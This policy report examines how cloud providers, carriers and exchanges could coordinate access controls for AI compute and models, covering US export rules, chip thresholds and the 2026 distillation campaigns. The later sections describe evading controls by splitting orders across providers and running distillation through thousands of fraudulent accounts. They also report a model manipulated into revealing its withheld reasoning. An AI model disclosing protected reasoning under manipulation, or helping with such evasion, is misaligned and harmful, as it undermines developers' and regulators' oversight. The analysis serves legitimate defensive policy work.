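# Coordinating access controls for AI compute and models across cloud providers, carriers and internet exchanges

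## Cloud providers, carriers and internet exchanges: who controls which access

Access controls for AI are rules, with some means of applying them, about who may rent the specialised chips that run AI models and who may use the models themselves. Most companies that develop or use AI own little of the equipment they depend on. A data centre for advanced models holds tens of thousands of chips and costs more than most of these companies could raise, so they use one over the internet and pay according to use.

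Three kinds of companies operate this infrastructure. Cloud providers own or lease data centres and rent out the machines inside. Carriers move internet or telephone traffic for others. Internet exchanges are sites where many networks connect and pass traffic to one another. Each operator decides for itself whom to serve, and nearly all have competitors.

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company could still rent time on those chips in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The chip seller and the data centre owner could both comply with the law while the customer used computing power that the ban was intended to keep from it.

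### The path of one request

A small engineering firm might use an AI model to check designs. It pays a reseller, a company that buys access to models or chips and sells it on. The firm has a contract with the reseller, and the reseller has one with a cloud provider, but the firm has no contract with the company that trained the model. The companies whose cables carry an engineer's question to the model and the answer back mostly have no dealings with the reseller.

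The reseller runs the account system and, usually, a server that forwards questions to the cloud provider. It holds the firm's name, payment details and login records, and it can read the engineer's question and close the firm's account. The cloud provider's customer is the reseller, so the engineer's question arrives mixed in with other clients' questions unless the reseller labels each user's traffic. If the provider objects to one client, it can either ask the reseller to act or cut off the reseller and all its clients.

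The question leaves the office through a carrier's lines and routers. The carrier knows which subscriber is sending traffic, where it is going, when, and how much, but encryption normally hides the question itself. The carrier can disconnect the subscriber or block a destination. Blocking a destination is imprecise because one address at a large cloud provider may serve a great many unrelated customers.

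The carrier may then hand the traffic over at an internet exchange, whose equipment is essentially a large switch joining its members' networks. An exchange can measure how much traffic passes between members and can refuse or disconnect a member. It has no account for the engineer or her firm. Large carriers and cloud providers also connect to each other directly, without an exchange.

Cloud providers run the data centres that house the chips. A model's developer may operate the model there, or the cloud provider may host it and sell access itself, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what four such services (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Bedrock) record and what they can do. All four meter each request in tokens, the fragments of text that hosts use as a billing unit, and link it to an authenticated account. They also keep some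 record of region, which shows where a request entered and how the service routed it, but not which machine computed the answer. Hosts can cap an account's rate of use, and Anthropic documents a sequence of slowing a customer down, then suspending access, then terminating it. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's standard retention period is 90 days.

Information about who the customer is and what they use is therefore split between companies. The reseller knows the customer's identity, the host knows which model someone used and how much, and the carrier knows which line the traffic took and where it went.

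### Renting chips and using a hosted model

The engineering firm used a model that someone else hosts. If it had rented chips and run its own software on them, the operator of the same data centre would have had much less to go on. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what a provider of rented compute can observe, from published privacy policies and from conversations with large and small providers. They left services that sell ready-made models out of their definition of a compute provider. Their findings on rented compute come to this:

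| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | name, billing address, card, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | type of chips ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster (a group of linked machines) | power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Single machine | how hard its chips and memory are working | Some do | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
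| Workload | code, training data, settings | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it |

Customers can least disguise the entries about quantity and most easily fake those about identity, which is a problem for a control meant to sort customers by who they are. Providers are also limited in what they can refuse. Heim and colleagues rated closing accounts as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely, but refusing to run one particular model was not possible without looking at the customer's code or data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (June 2026) gives little reason to think that this has changed. It suggests that monitoring content on rented hardware might need advances in confidential computing, a family of techniques that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner, and questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially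 viable.

A model host runs the model itself, so it can filter answers as well as count them. Its difficulty is the number of customers and how quickly they arrive. Ansari points out that checks on training compute deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas a model host receives a large volume of small requests, many of them generated by programs. The four services currently authenticate accounts. Ansari distinguishes this from full customer verification, often called know your customer (KYC), which means establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do.

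Compute controls are meant to stop someone from training or running a powerful model of their own, while model access controls are meant to stop people from misusing a particular model or imitating it through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Neither control makes the other unnecessary, since a customer refused by every model host can still rent chips and run a model that its developer has published for download. A customer that owns suitable hardware can do this without any operator's permission.

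Carriers and exchanges can observe even less when the customer rents compute. A large training run exchanges a great deal of data between machines in the same building, but Heim and colleagues expected it to communicate little with outside networks. A run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks may therefore be hard to identify from the traffic on a carrier's lines.

### A customer turned away by one provider

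Suppose a company wants to rent 10,000 AI chips for a month. The first cloud provider it approaches checks its ownership, finds a parent company on a government's restricted list, and declines. The company then applies to a second provider in a subsidiary's name, with a different bank card. The second provider, unaware of the refusal, checks only that the card works and provides the chips. It has broken no promise, and the first provider's check has delayed the customer by perhaps a day.

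Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of overseeing AI chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concluded that customer verification is technically straightforward inside one company but hard to coordinate between companies. A customer whom one provider has refused can spread its work over several others, or over several countries.

Splitting also lets a customer avoid refusal in the first place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula by which a provider would add up each customer's use:

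operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

If each of the 10,000 chips has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and works at 40% of it for 30 days, the total is about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This is just above the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the customer divides the order equally among three providers, each correctly records about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the threshold. The paper therefore concludes that compute audits would probably need a platform on which cloud providers share information. Heim and colleagues compare splitting orders this way to "structuring" in banking, where a client breaks a large payment into small ones to stay under the reporting limit.

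How well the arithmetic applies in practice depends on the job. Answering users' questions is easy to divide because each question is separate from the next. Training is harder to divide. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that large systems still needed chips in one place. By 2026, Ansari was describing training methods that need far less communication between sites, so this obstacle is probably weaker than it was. One provider's refusal can still be useful if the remaining providers are more expensive, slower or short of capacity, so it is important to know how many there are.

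### Coverage and enforcement

Coverage is the share of operators, capacity or traffic to which a control nominally applies. Enforcement means refusing what the control forbids. If eight of ten equally sized cloud providers sign an agreement to verify customers, coverage is 80%. If two of those eight never check anyone, only 60% of capacity is under enforcement, and a customer who wants to avoid verification can use any of the other four providers.

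Measured coverage also depends on what one counts. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis, breaks down the $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold in its third fiscal quarter. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of it. The other $47.5 billion went to AI laboratories and to neoclouds, newer firms that specialise in renting out AI computing capacity. An agreement among all the hyperscalers would involve only a handful of companies but cover about 56% of those purchases. The percentage is a rough guide at best, because one quarter's sales differ from installed capacity and hyperscalers also design their own chips. Even so, the uncovered part is many times larger than the order for 10,000 chips, and a refused customer needs only enough capacity for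 its own job.

Whether an operator enforces a control that covers it depends partly on whether the control is a standard, a contract term or a law. A standard describes what operators should do and binds only those that adopt it. A contract term binds the companies that sign it, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing supply or service. A law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and a state can enforce it. One example is the US rule of November 2026, which requires licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

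A contract can be stricter than the law. Nvidia had already said that it would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that companies selling Nvidia's chips then told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity was for Chinese renters. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have since come up for resale, many of them originally meant for data centres that serve Chinese firms. The sellers' condition followed the US rule within days, so we cannot tell from the resales which had the greater effect.

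Different kinds of rules can also be combined. A law may require operators to follow a standard, and a supplier may write the same standard into its contracts, which then extend it to countries where the law does not apply.

### The parts of a coordinated control

Operators need four things to coordinate their refusals: a common rule about whom to refuse, a common way to verify customers' identities, a way to tell each other about refusals, and a way to test whether members comply. In the example of the 10,000 chips, the second provider lacked the first three, and nobody was able to notice. Carriers and exchanges have different information from cloud providers, so they don't need to perform the same checks, but their duties have to support the same rule.

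As of early December 2026, no public scheme appears to coordinate AI access controls across cloud providers, carriers and exchanges. US export law supplies part of a common rule, at least for the chips it covers, and touches on verification. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a January 2026 US rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to those two markets. Exporters must send the government a description of the recipient's customer-verification procedures and a list of intended remote users in certain countries. Those procedures can differ between recipients, so the requirement does not establish a common verification method.

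Providers have fewer ways to tell each other which customers they have refused. The US Commerce Department publishes an Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions, which any provider can consult, but companies' own decisions are shared less readily. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company suspected of diverting chips to China, on its internal "no sell" list, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That decision applied only to Nvidia's sales, and other suppliers had to decide for themselves whether to deal with Megaspeed. However, Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk.

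The nearest model for testing compliance comes from outside AI. MANRS, short for Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, is a voluntary scheme to stop networks from misdirecting one another's internet traffic. It began with nine participants and now has around 1,300. Lopez Aguilar (2025), in a presentation for the Global Cyber Alliance, which supports the scheme, describes its two pillars as a minimum security baseline and a public measurement of how well participants meet it. MANRS launched a programme for network operators in 2014, one for exchanges in 2018, and one for cloud providers and content delivery networks (companies that store copies of websites close to their readers) in 2020. Help Net Security's *MANRS to help secure large hubs of the internet* reports that the American carrier Comcast and the Toronto exchange TORIX also sat on the task force that agreed the cloud providers'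 duties.

All three kinds of operator have accepted a shared baseline at least once, although it took six years to get from the first programme to the one for cloud providers. AI access controls could be organised in a similar way, but the incentives are much less comparable. A network that signs its routes publishes a record of which network may announce its internet addresses, so that other networks can recognise false announcements. It can do this without turning away paying customers, whereas a cloud provider that applies an access control loses revenue to competitors that do not. Compliance is also harder to measure, because outsiders can observe much of internet routing from public data, but cloud providers keep their customer checks and the names of the customers they turn away private.

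## Writing the customer check for rented AI compute

A cloud provider that wants to refuse certain customers has to decide whom to question, how large an order must be before it asks, and which answers to accept. Banks have followed know-your-customer rules for decades, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending them to AI. The US government would require providers to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, keep records on them, and report those that appear high-risk. The threshold would change with the technology so that most customers would never reach it.

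Egan and Heim expected rented compute to be easier to control than chips. A provider can choose how much compute to supply and stop at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold. In 2024 Heim and colleagues added that providers could use billing and machine data, which many already collect, to estimate how much compute a job had used and often to infer whether it was training a model or running one, without reading the customer's code.

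The idea covered every very large customer, American or foreign. The rules the United States has written since then cover only foreign customers, and the one now in force is mainly about China.

### From the 2024 proposal to the November 2026 rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the size of the account, and take responsibility for their foreign resellers' checks. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity check was based on a 2021 order, which that revocation did not affect.

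Export law also had a gap, which the law firm Wiley traces to January 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

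Customer checks entered export law as a condition on chip sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau, and began to judge applications case by case. The change covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which fall below 21,000 on the bureau's scale of total processing performance (TPP). In return, the bureau requires the recipient to verify its customers in a way that prevents unauthorised remote use. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that a US laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test the chips first. These conditions apply only to buyers of those chips and do not cover a Chinese company that rents better ones elsewhere.

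In later guidance, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements on sales to companies headquartered in China even when the purchasing entity was outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

Congress has been working on a more direct route, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export-control statute from shipping a controlled item to using it over a network. The House of Representatives passed the act in January 2026, but it was not yet law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it as upcoming legislation. The day before, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed a group of chip bills for the year-end defence package, according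 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. That group may or may not include this act.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted first, with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. An interim final rule is binding while the agency is still collecting comments on it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits on shipments. It credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

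The rule applies the licence requirement to the chips and does not declare renting to be an export. Anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to certain companies. Wiley reads the rule as preserving the 2009 position in a much narrower form.

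### Whom to check

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to separate foreign customers from domestic ones. A provider can't know which customers are foreign without asking, so it would have had to ask all of them.

The November rule covers any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the bureau's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Hong Kong. It also covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if all its staff are Singaporean, but not a German manufacturer with Chinese engineers.

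The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "direct or indirect access", so a data centre whose customer is a reseller in Kuala Lumpur also has to find out whom the reseller serves. It can either make the reseller disclose its clients or accept the reseller's word.

### Above what amount

A threshold can apply to the total computation in a job or to the capacity a customer has at one moment. The formula in the previous section and the European Union's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations measure the total. The November rule measures capacity and sets the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips concerned.

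To find a chip's TPP, one takes the greatest number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Makers often advertise a higher rate that a chip reaches only when many of the numbers are zero, and this rate doesn't count. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758. The same arithmetic, from the makers' published specifications, gives the following for other chips:

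| Chip | Trillion operations per second (8-bit) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

A cluster of 758 H100s fills 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, while a data centre for advanced models holds tens of thousands of chips. The cluster is also far below the threshold in the American executive order of October 2023, which required reports on clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Twelve million TPP is about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision, less than a sixtieth of that threshold. The 2023 order was meant to identify the developers of the world's largest models, whereas the 2026 rule is meant to keep useful quantities of compute from particular companies.

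A capacity threshold is practical for the operator, who knows the capacity from the order before any job has run. A threshold on total computation requires metering, and a provider may find that a customer has crossed it only when the work is nearly finished. The disadvantage of a capacity threshold is that it does not depend on how long the customer rents the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for one afternoon is over the threshold, while one that rents 757 stays below it however long it keeps them. At 40% utilisation, and taking 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each chip as before, 757 H100s would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 382 days.

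A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. A customer can rent 2,403 A100s under a limit of 12,000,000 TPP, but only 333 B200s. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that the government would revise, and this one will need revising to stay at the same level relative to the frontier.

### Evidence of identity and ownership

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses used to log in. For a company, providers would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who exercised substantial control or held at least a quarter of the ownership. According to Heim and colleagues, most items on the first list are the ones customers can disguise most easily. Ownership is harder to falsify because company registers, audited accounts and lenders' records provide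 evidence of it, though a nominee shareholder can still hide the real owner.

The November rule's summary calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries, but does not list the documents required. This due diligence covers more than the facts that determine whether a customer needs a licence. If a Chinese investor owns 40% of a Singapore company, the operator should investigate that holding, but the company needs a licence only if its head office, or that of its ultimate parent, is in a listed country. A firm that has moved its registered head office from Shenzhen to Singapore but left its founders and engineers in Shenzhen is harder to assess, and an operator would be wise to record the reasons for its decision.

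US export regulations define "knowledge" broadly, and that definition determines what an operator must find out. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials may infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. Not knowing the answer therefore does not by itself protect an operator that never asked about ownership. An operator is in a much better position if it asked, received plausible forged documents and had no reason to doubt them.

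Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, says that a supplier is judged on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If it sold the chips in good faith and the data centre later took on Chinese customers above the threshold, the change of use is itself a transfer that needs a licence. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then obtain that licence, even if they had nothing to do with the original sale.

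### What to record and whom to tell

Checking a customer only when it opens an account is not enough, because the use of a data centre can change. The operator needs a running total of the TPP it supplies to companies from the listed countries, with the date of each change. It also needs to keep its evidence of who owns each customer and which of its sites work together. Export regulations generally require companies to keep such records for five years. The 2024 proposal would have required keeping them for two years after the account was closed or last used.

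The rules differ in what information reaches the government. The 2024 proposal would have required a provider to certify its verification programme every year and report a suspect training run within 15 days. The January 2026 rule requires a list of remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, which PolicyRisk identifies as Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Under the November rule, the government learns of a Chinese customer mainly when somebody applies for a licence.

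None of these arrangements includes notifying other operators. The November rule therefore gives providers the shared criterion that the two in the previous section lacked, but no way to tell other operators about customers they refuse.

### What happens on a match

An operator that finds a covered customer above the threshold can refuse the customer, reduce the order, or arrange for a licence application. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so a match is not a ban. Below the threshold, the operator may serve the customer as before unless another restriction applies.

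One exemption from the data-centre requirement covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The exemption is sensible trade policy, but it is hard for operators to apply. An operator can count the chips but can't normally inspect the workload, and a customer with 2,000 chips for product recommendations could run a language model on some of them. The operator can compare the pattern of machine use with what the customer declared, but otherwise has to rely on the customer's word.

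A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Companies with an American head office or ultimate parent are exempt if they submit a monthly report, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption does not cover the data-centre requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence but needs one to use them to serve a large Chinese customer.

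Data centres that were already serving such customers had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that carries on without one will, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". This threatens future purchases, so it is serious for a company that must keep buying new chips to stay in business, but less so for one that plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

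### Dividing the order among unconnected operators

If the company that wanted 10,000 chips for a month were Chinese and the chips were H100s, its order would come to about 158 million TPP, thirteen times the threshold. Splitting the order among three providers, which was enough to hide the job from a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would no longer work, because each third would be about 53 million TPP. But if the company used fourteen providers, each would supply about 715 chips, or 11.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold.

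Morrison Foerster reports that the rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to a set of "linked data centres", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. One operator with three sites under common scheduling software therefore has to count them together. But an order split among fourteen companies whose data centres aren't linked in this way stays under the threshold, because the test doesn't add up one customer's purchases from all of them.

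Deliberately dividing the order may still be illegal, even though no single part of it needs a licence, because American export regulations separately forbid acting with intent to evade them. But someone would have to notice the division, and each operator sees only an order for 715 chips, which is fewer than the 757 the company is allowed to rent.

The definition of linking may also cover more than operators expect. If the customer uses software to join the fourteen sites and train one model across them, the sites are sharing resources and balancing a workload, arguably as a unified whole. This comes closer to the definition than using the sites to answer separate questions from the public, which involves no such sharing or balancing. But an operator that knew nothing of the other thirteen sites would presumably lack the "knowledge" that triggers the licence.

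It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the compute it supplies to separate customers in the same data centre, because the bureau's explanation refers in one place to compute supplied to "an entity" from a listed country and in others to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each have a combined 15.8 million TPP, so the operator would need a licence if it had to add them up, but would be far below the threshold if it counted each one separately. If the totals are combined, our customer would have to find fourteen data centres with almost no other Chinese clients, since its 715 chips in each would leave room for only about forty more. A cautious operator will combine them until the bureau clarifies the point, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as the issues most worth raising in comments.

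A lower threshold would not close this gap, because the operators still could not see one another's totals. If the limit were halved to 6,000,000 TPP, the customer would need twenty-seven contracts instead of fourteen, which is more trouble, but many more innocent orders would also be examined.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The argument in favour is mostly about consistency. If a licence requirement stops a company from buying chips but lets it rent an unlimited number across a border, the requirement hardly restricts who may use them. The bureau is concerned with use. Its text mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and a model trained in Malaysia serves those purposes as well as one trained in Shenzhen. Egan and Heim also point out that access is reversible. If the bureau was wrong about a customer, a data centre can cut that customer off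 the same day.

The rule also helps providers share a control, though its drafters may not have intended this. It gives operators in many countries the same criterion at the same time, without requiring their agreement, because nearly all of them want the same chips. It is much easier to get a second provider to care about the first provider's reasons when both need the same government's permission for their next chip delivery.

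Verification creates a privacy risk because it builds up files on owners and directors, which can leak or be used for other purposes. The 2024 proposal raised this concern because it would have covered individuals with tiny accounts and logged the addresses they connected from. The November rule raises it much less. It covers companies, much of the evidence is in public registers, and the threshold depends on headquarters and chip counts, which an operator can establish without looking at anyone's data. However, if operators must add up all their Chinese customers, they will have to question small ones too. Operators will also be tempted to look at workloads, because that is the only way to be sure the recommender exemption applies.

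*Reach beyond US borders.* A Malaysian company with a Chinese client and a data centre in Malaysia may reasonably ask why it needs permission from Washington. The American answer is that the rule follows American technology, and that a company that doesn't want the conditions can buy other chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule allows no *de minimis* exception, so a controlled American chip stays controlled inside a server made abroad, however small its share of the value. The bureau also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system. The decision then also involves the host government, which may have conflicting rules of its own.

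Fairness also matters here, because operators who built data centres for Chinese tenants could point to the bureau's advice of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of such earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The 90-day period softens the change but does not settle whether those deployments were lawful. The Remote Access Security Act would leave less room for dispute in future, because it names remote access, while the regulation has to cover it through the movement of chips.

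An operator needs lawyers and time to trace a customer's ownership, and may also have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The check itself looks affordable given the size of the orders. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 758 H100s bring in about $13 million a year, and few businesses take on a client of that size without some inquiry. The main cost is lost business, which is harder to dismiss. The rule is meant to stop some of that business, but the loss will hurt an operator with few other clients more than a hyperscaler. Small operators also bear more of the legal uncertainty, because they have less revenue to absorb the cost of a wrong guess about which sites are "linked".

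*Enforceability.* Companies that can smuggle chips have no need to rent them. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm tracks the supply chain, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records receiving from Taiwan is 75 times more than the value Taiwan records sending there. Much of such a gap can arise without smuggling, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it shipped them. The category also includes ordinary servers. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

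If they are right, there was already a good deal of evasion under the older, simpler rule on shipments. A check on renting is easier to enforce in that a data centre of any size has an address, a power contract and lenders, and officials can return to it, whereas a smuggled chip is hard to find again. But it is also harder to enforce in that a front company can pass a customer check without moving any hardware.

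Companies can also avoid the rule without deception. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The licence requirement applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and chips sold and installed inside the United States appear to involve none of these. The 2024 proposal would have partly addressed this by subjecting foreign customers of American cloud providers to an identity check, but it would not clearly have covered a company that built the data centre for itself.

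### Effects in the first weeks

By 5 December, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and the deadline for existing services was still ten weeks away. Most of what can be observed so far is caution among suppliers and lenders. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

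These reactions go beyond what the rule requires. It allows shipments under licence, exempts American-owned buyers in those countries, and gives goods already in transit on 19 November until 21 December to arrive. Suppliers seem to have stopped supplying before sorting their customers, as one would expect when the penalty for a mistake is severe and nobody yet knows how the bureau will interpret its own definitions. The data-centre requirement is also only one of several causes. The new licence for the five countries would have slowed deliveries without it, and Nvidia's sellers have imposed their own conditions.

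AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The summary labels its story as single-source and not yet independently confirmed. That source is the article by Nanos and colleagues, who also mention at least $11 billion for 2026, based on public trade statistics. The second figure appears to describe server shipments rather than lost cloud contracts, so it cannot be used to check the first. Even if accurate, the $12.58 billion figure does not separate cancelled orders from any that will go ahead in March with a licence.

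Delaying a data centre also does not necessarily leave a Chinese laboratory without compute. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may move training to data centres at home and keep running their finished models overseas. They could easily divide that overseas work among operators who each stay below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP.

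## Applying one access rule to a model sold through many channels

The November rule is based on the number of chips, so it matters to companies that want to train or run their own models. A company can also pay to use a model that someone else runs, which takes little more than an account and a means of payment. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly, and they are also sold by Amazon through Bedrock, by Google through Vertex AI, and by resellers. Each seller has its own procedure for opening accounts. Customers who switch cloud providers may have to accept slower chips, but they can switch between sellers of Claude and still get the same model.

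Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, has tested these arrangements harder than any other use. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers openly distill their own models into smaller versions, and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission. They need far more answers than one account could request without attracting attention, so they use many accounts and have a strong incentive to open them with several sellers.

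### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories had put over 16 million exchanges through Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
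| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents |

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy office worker might reach in a few months. Usage varied widely, since Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even so, an analyst who looked at a typical account by itself would have found little to object to. Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts. Groups of them asked about the same narrow subjects in nearly the same words, and some shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

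Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the laboratories went through unauthorised resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

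On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation described the same pattern across the industry in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The requests went through the developers' own services, cloud providers, and aggregators, which are resellers that offer many developers' models through one account and often remove the information that identifies the user. According to the agencies, the companies deliberately spread their work over several providers "to avoid single-point detection" and shifted it automatically when a seller blocked one route.

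OpenAI published its own account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The campaign began in the first week of July and targeted protected reasoning, the record a model makes while it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from customers. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing this record, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign.

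Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that lost data and from their government. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI attributed parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence. Anthropic gave more detail. It matched request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' accusations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

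In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. This mistake doesn't undermine the general pattern, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported from their own records. But it makes the advisory weaker evidence about which company took what, and for the agencies' larger claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work.

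### Location or ownership

A common rule must first define who may buy, and sellers currently apply two different tests. Under a location test, a seller refuses customers in certain countries, and it can usually tell where a customer is from their billing and IP addresses. Under an ownership test, it also refuses companies elsewhere whose parent company is in one of those countries. Anthropic applies an ownership test and refuses Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. In September 2025 it set the limit at more than 50% direct or indirect ownership by companies headquartered in places it does not serve.

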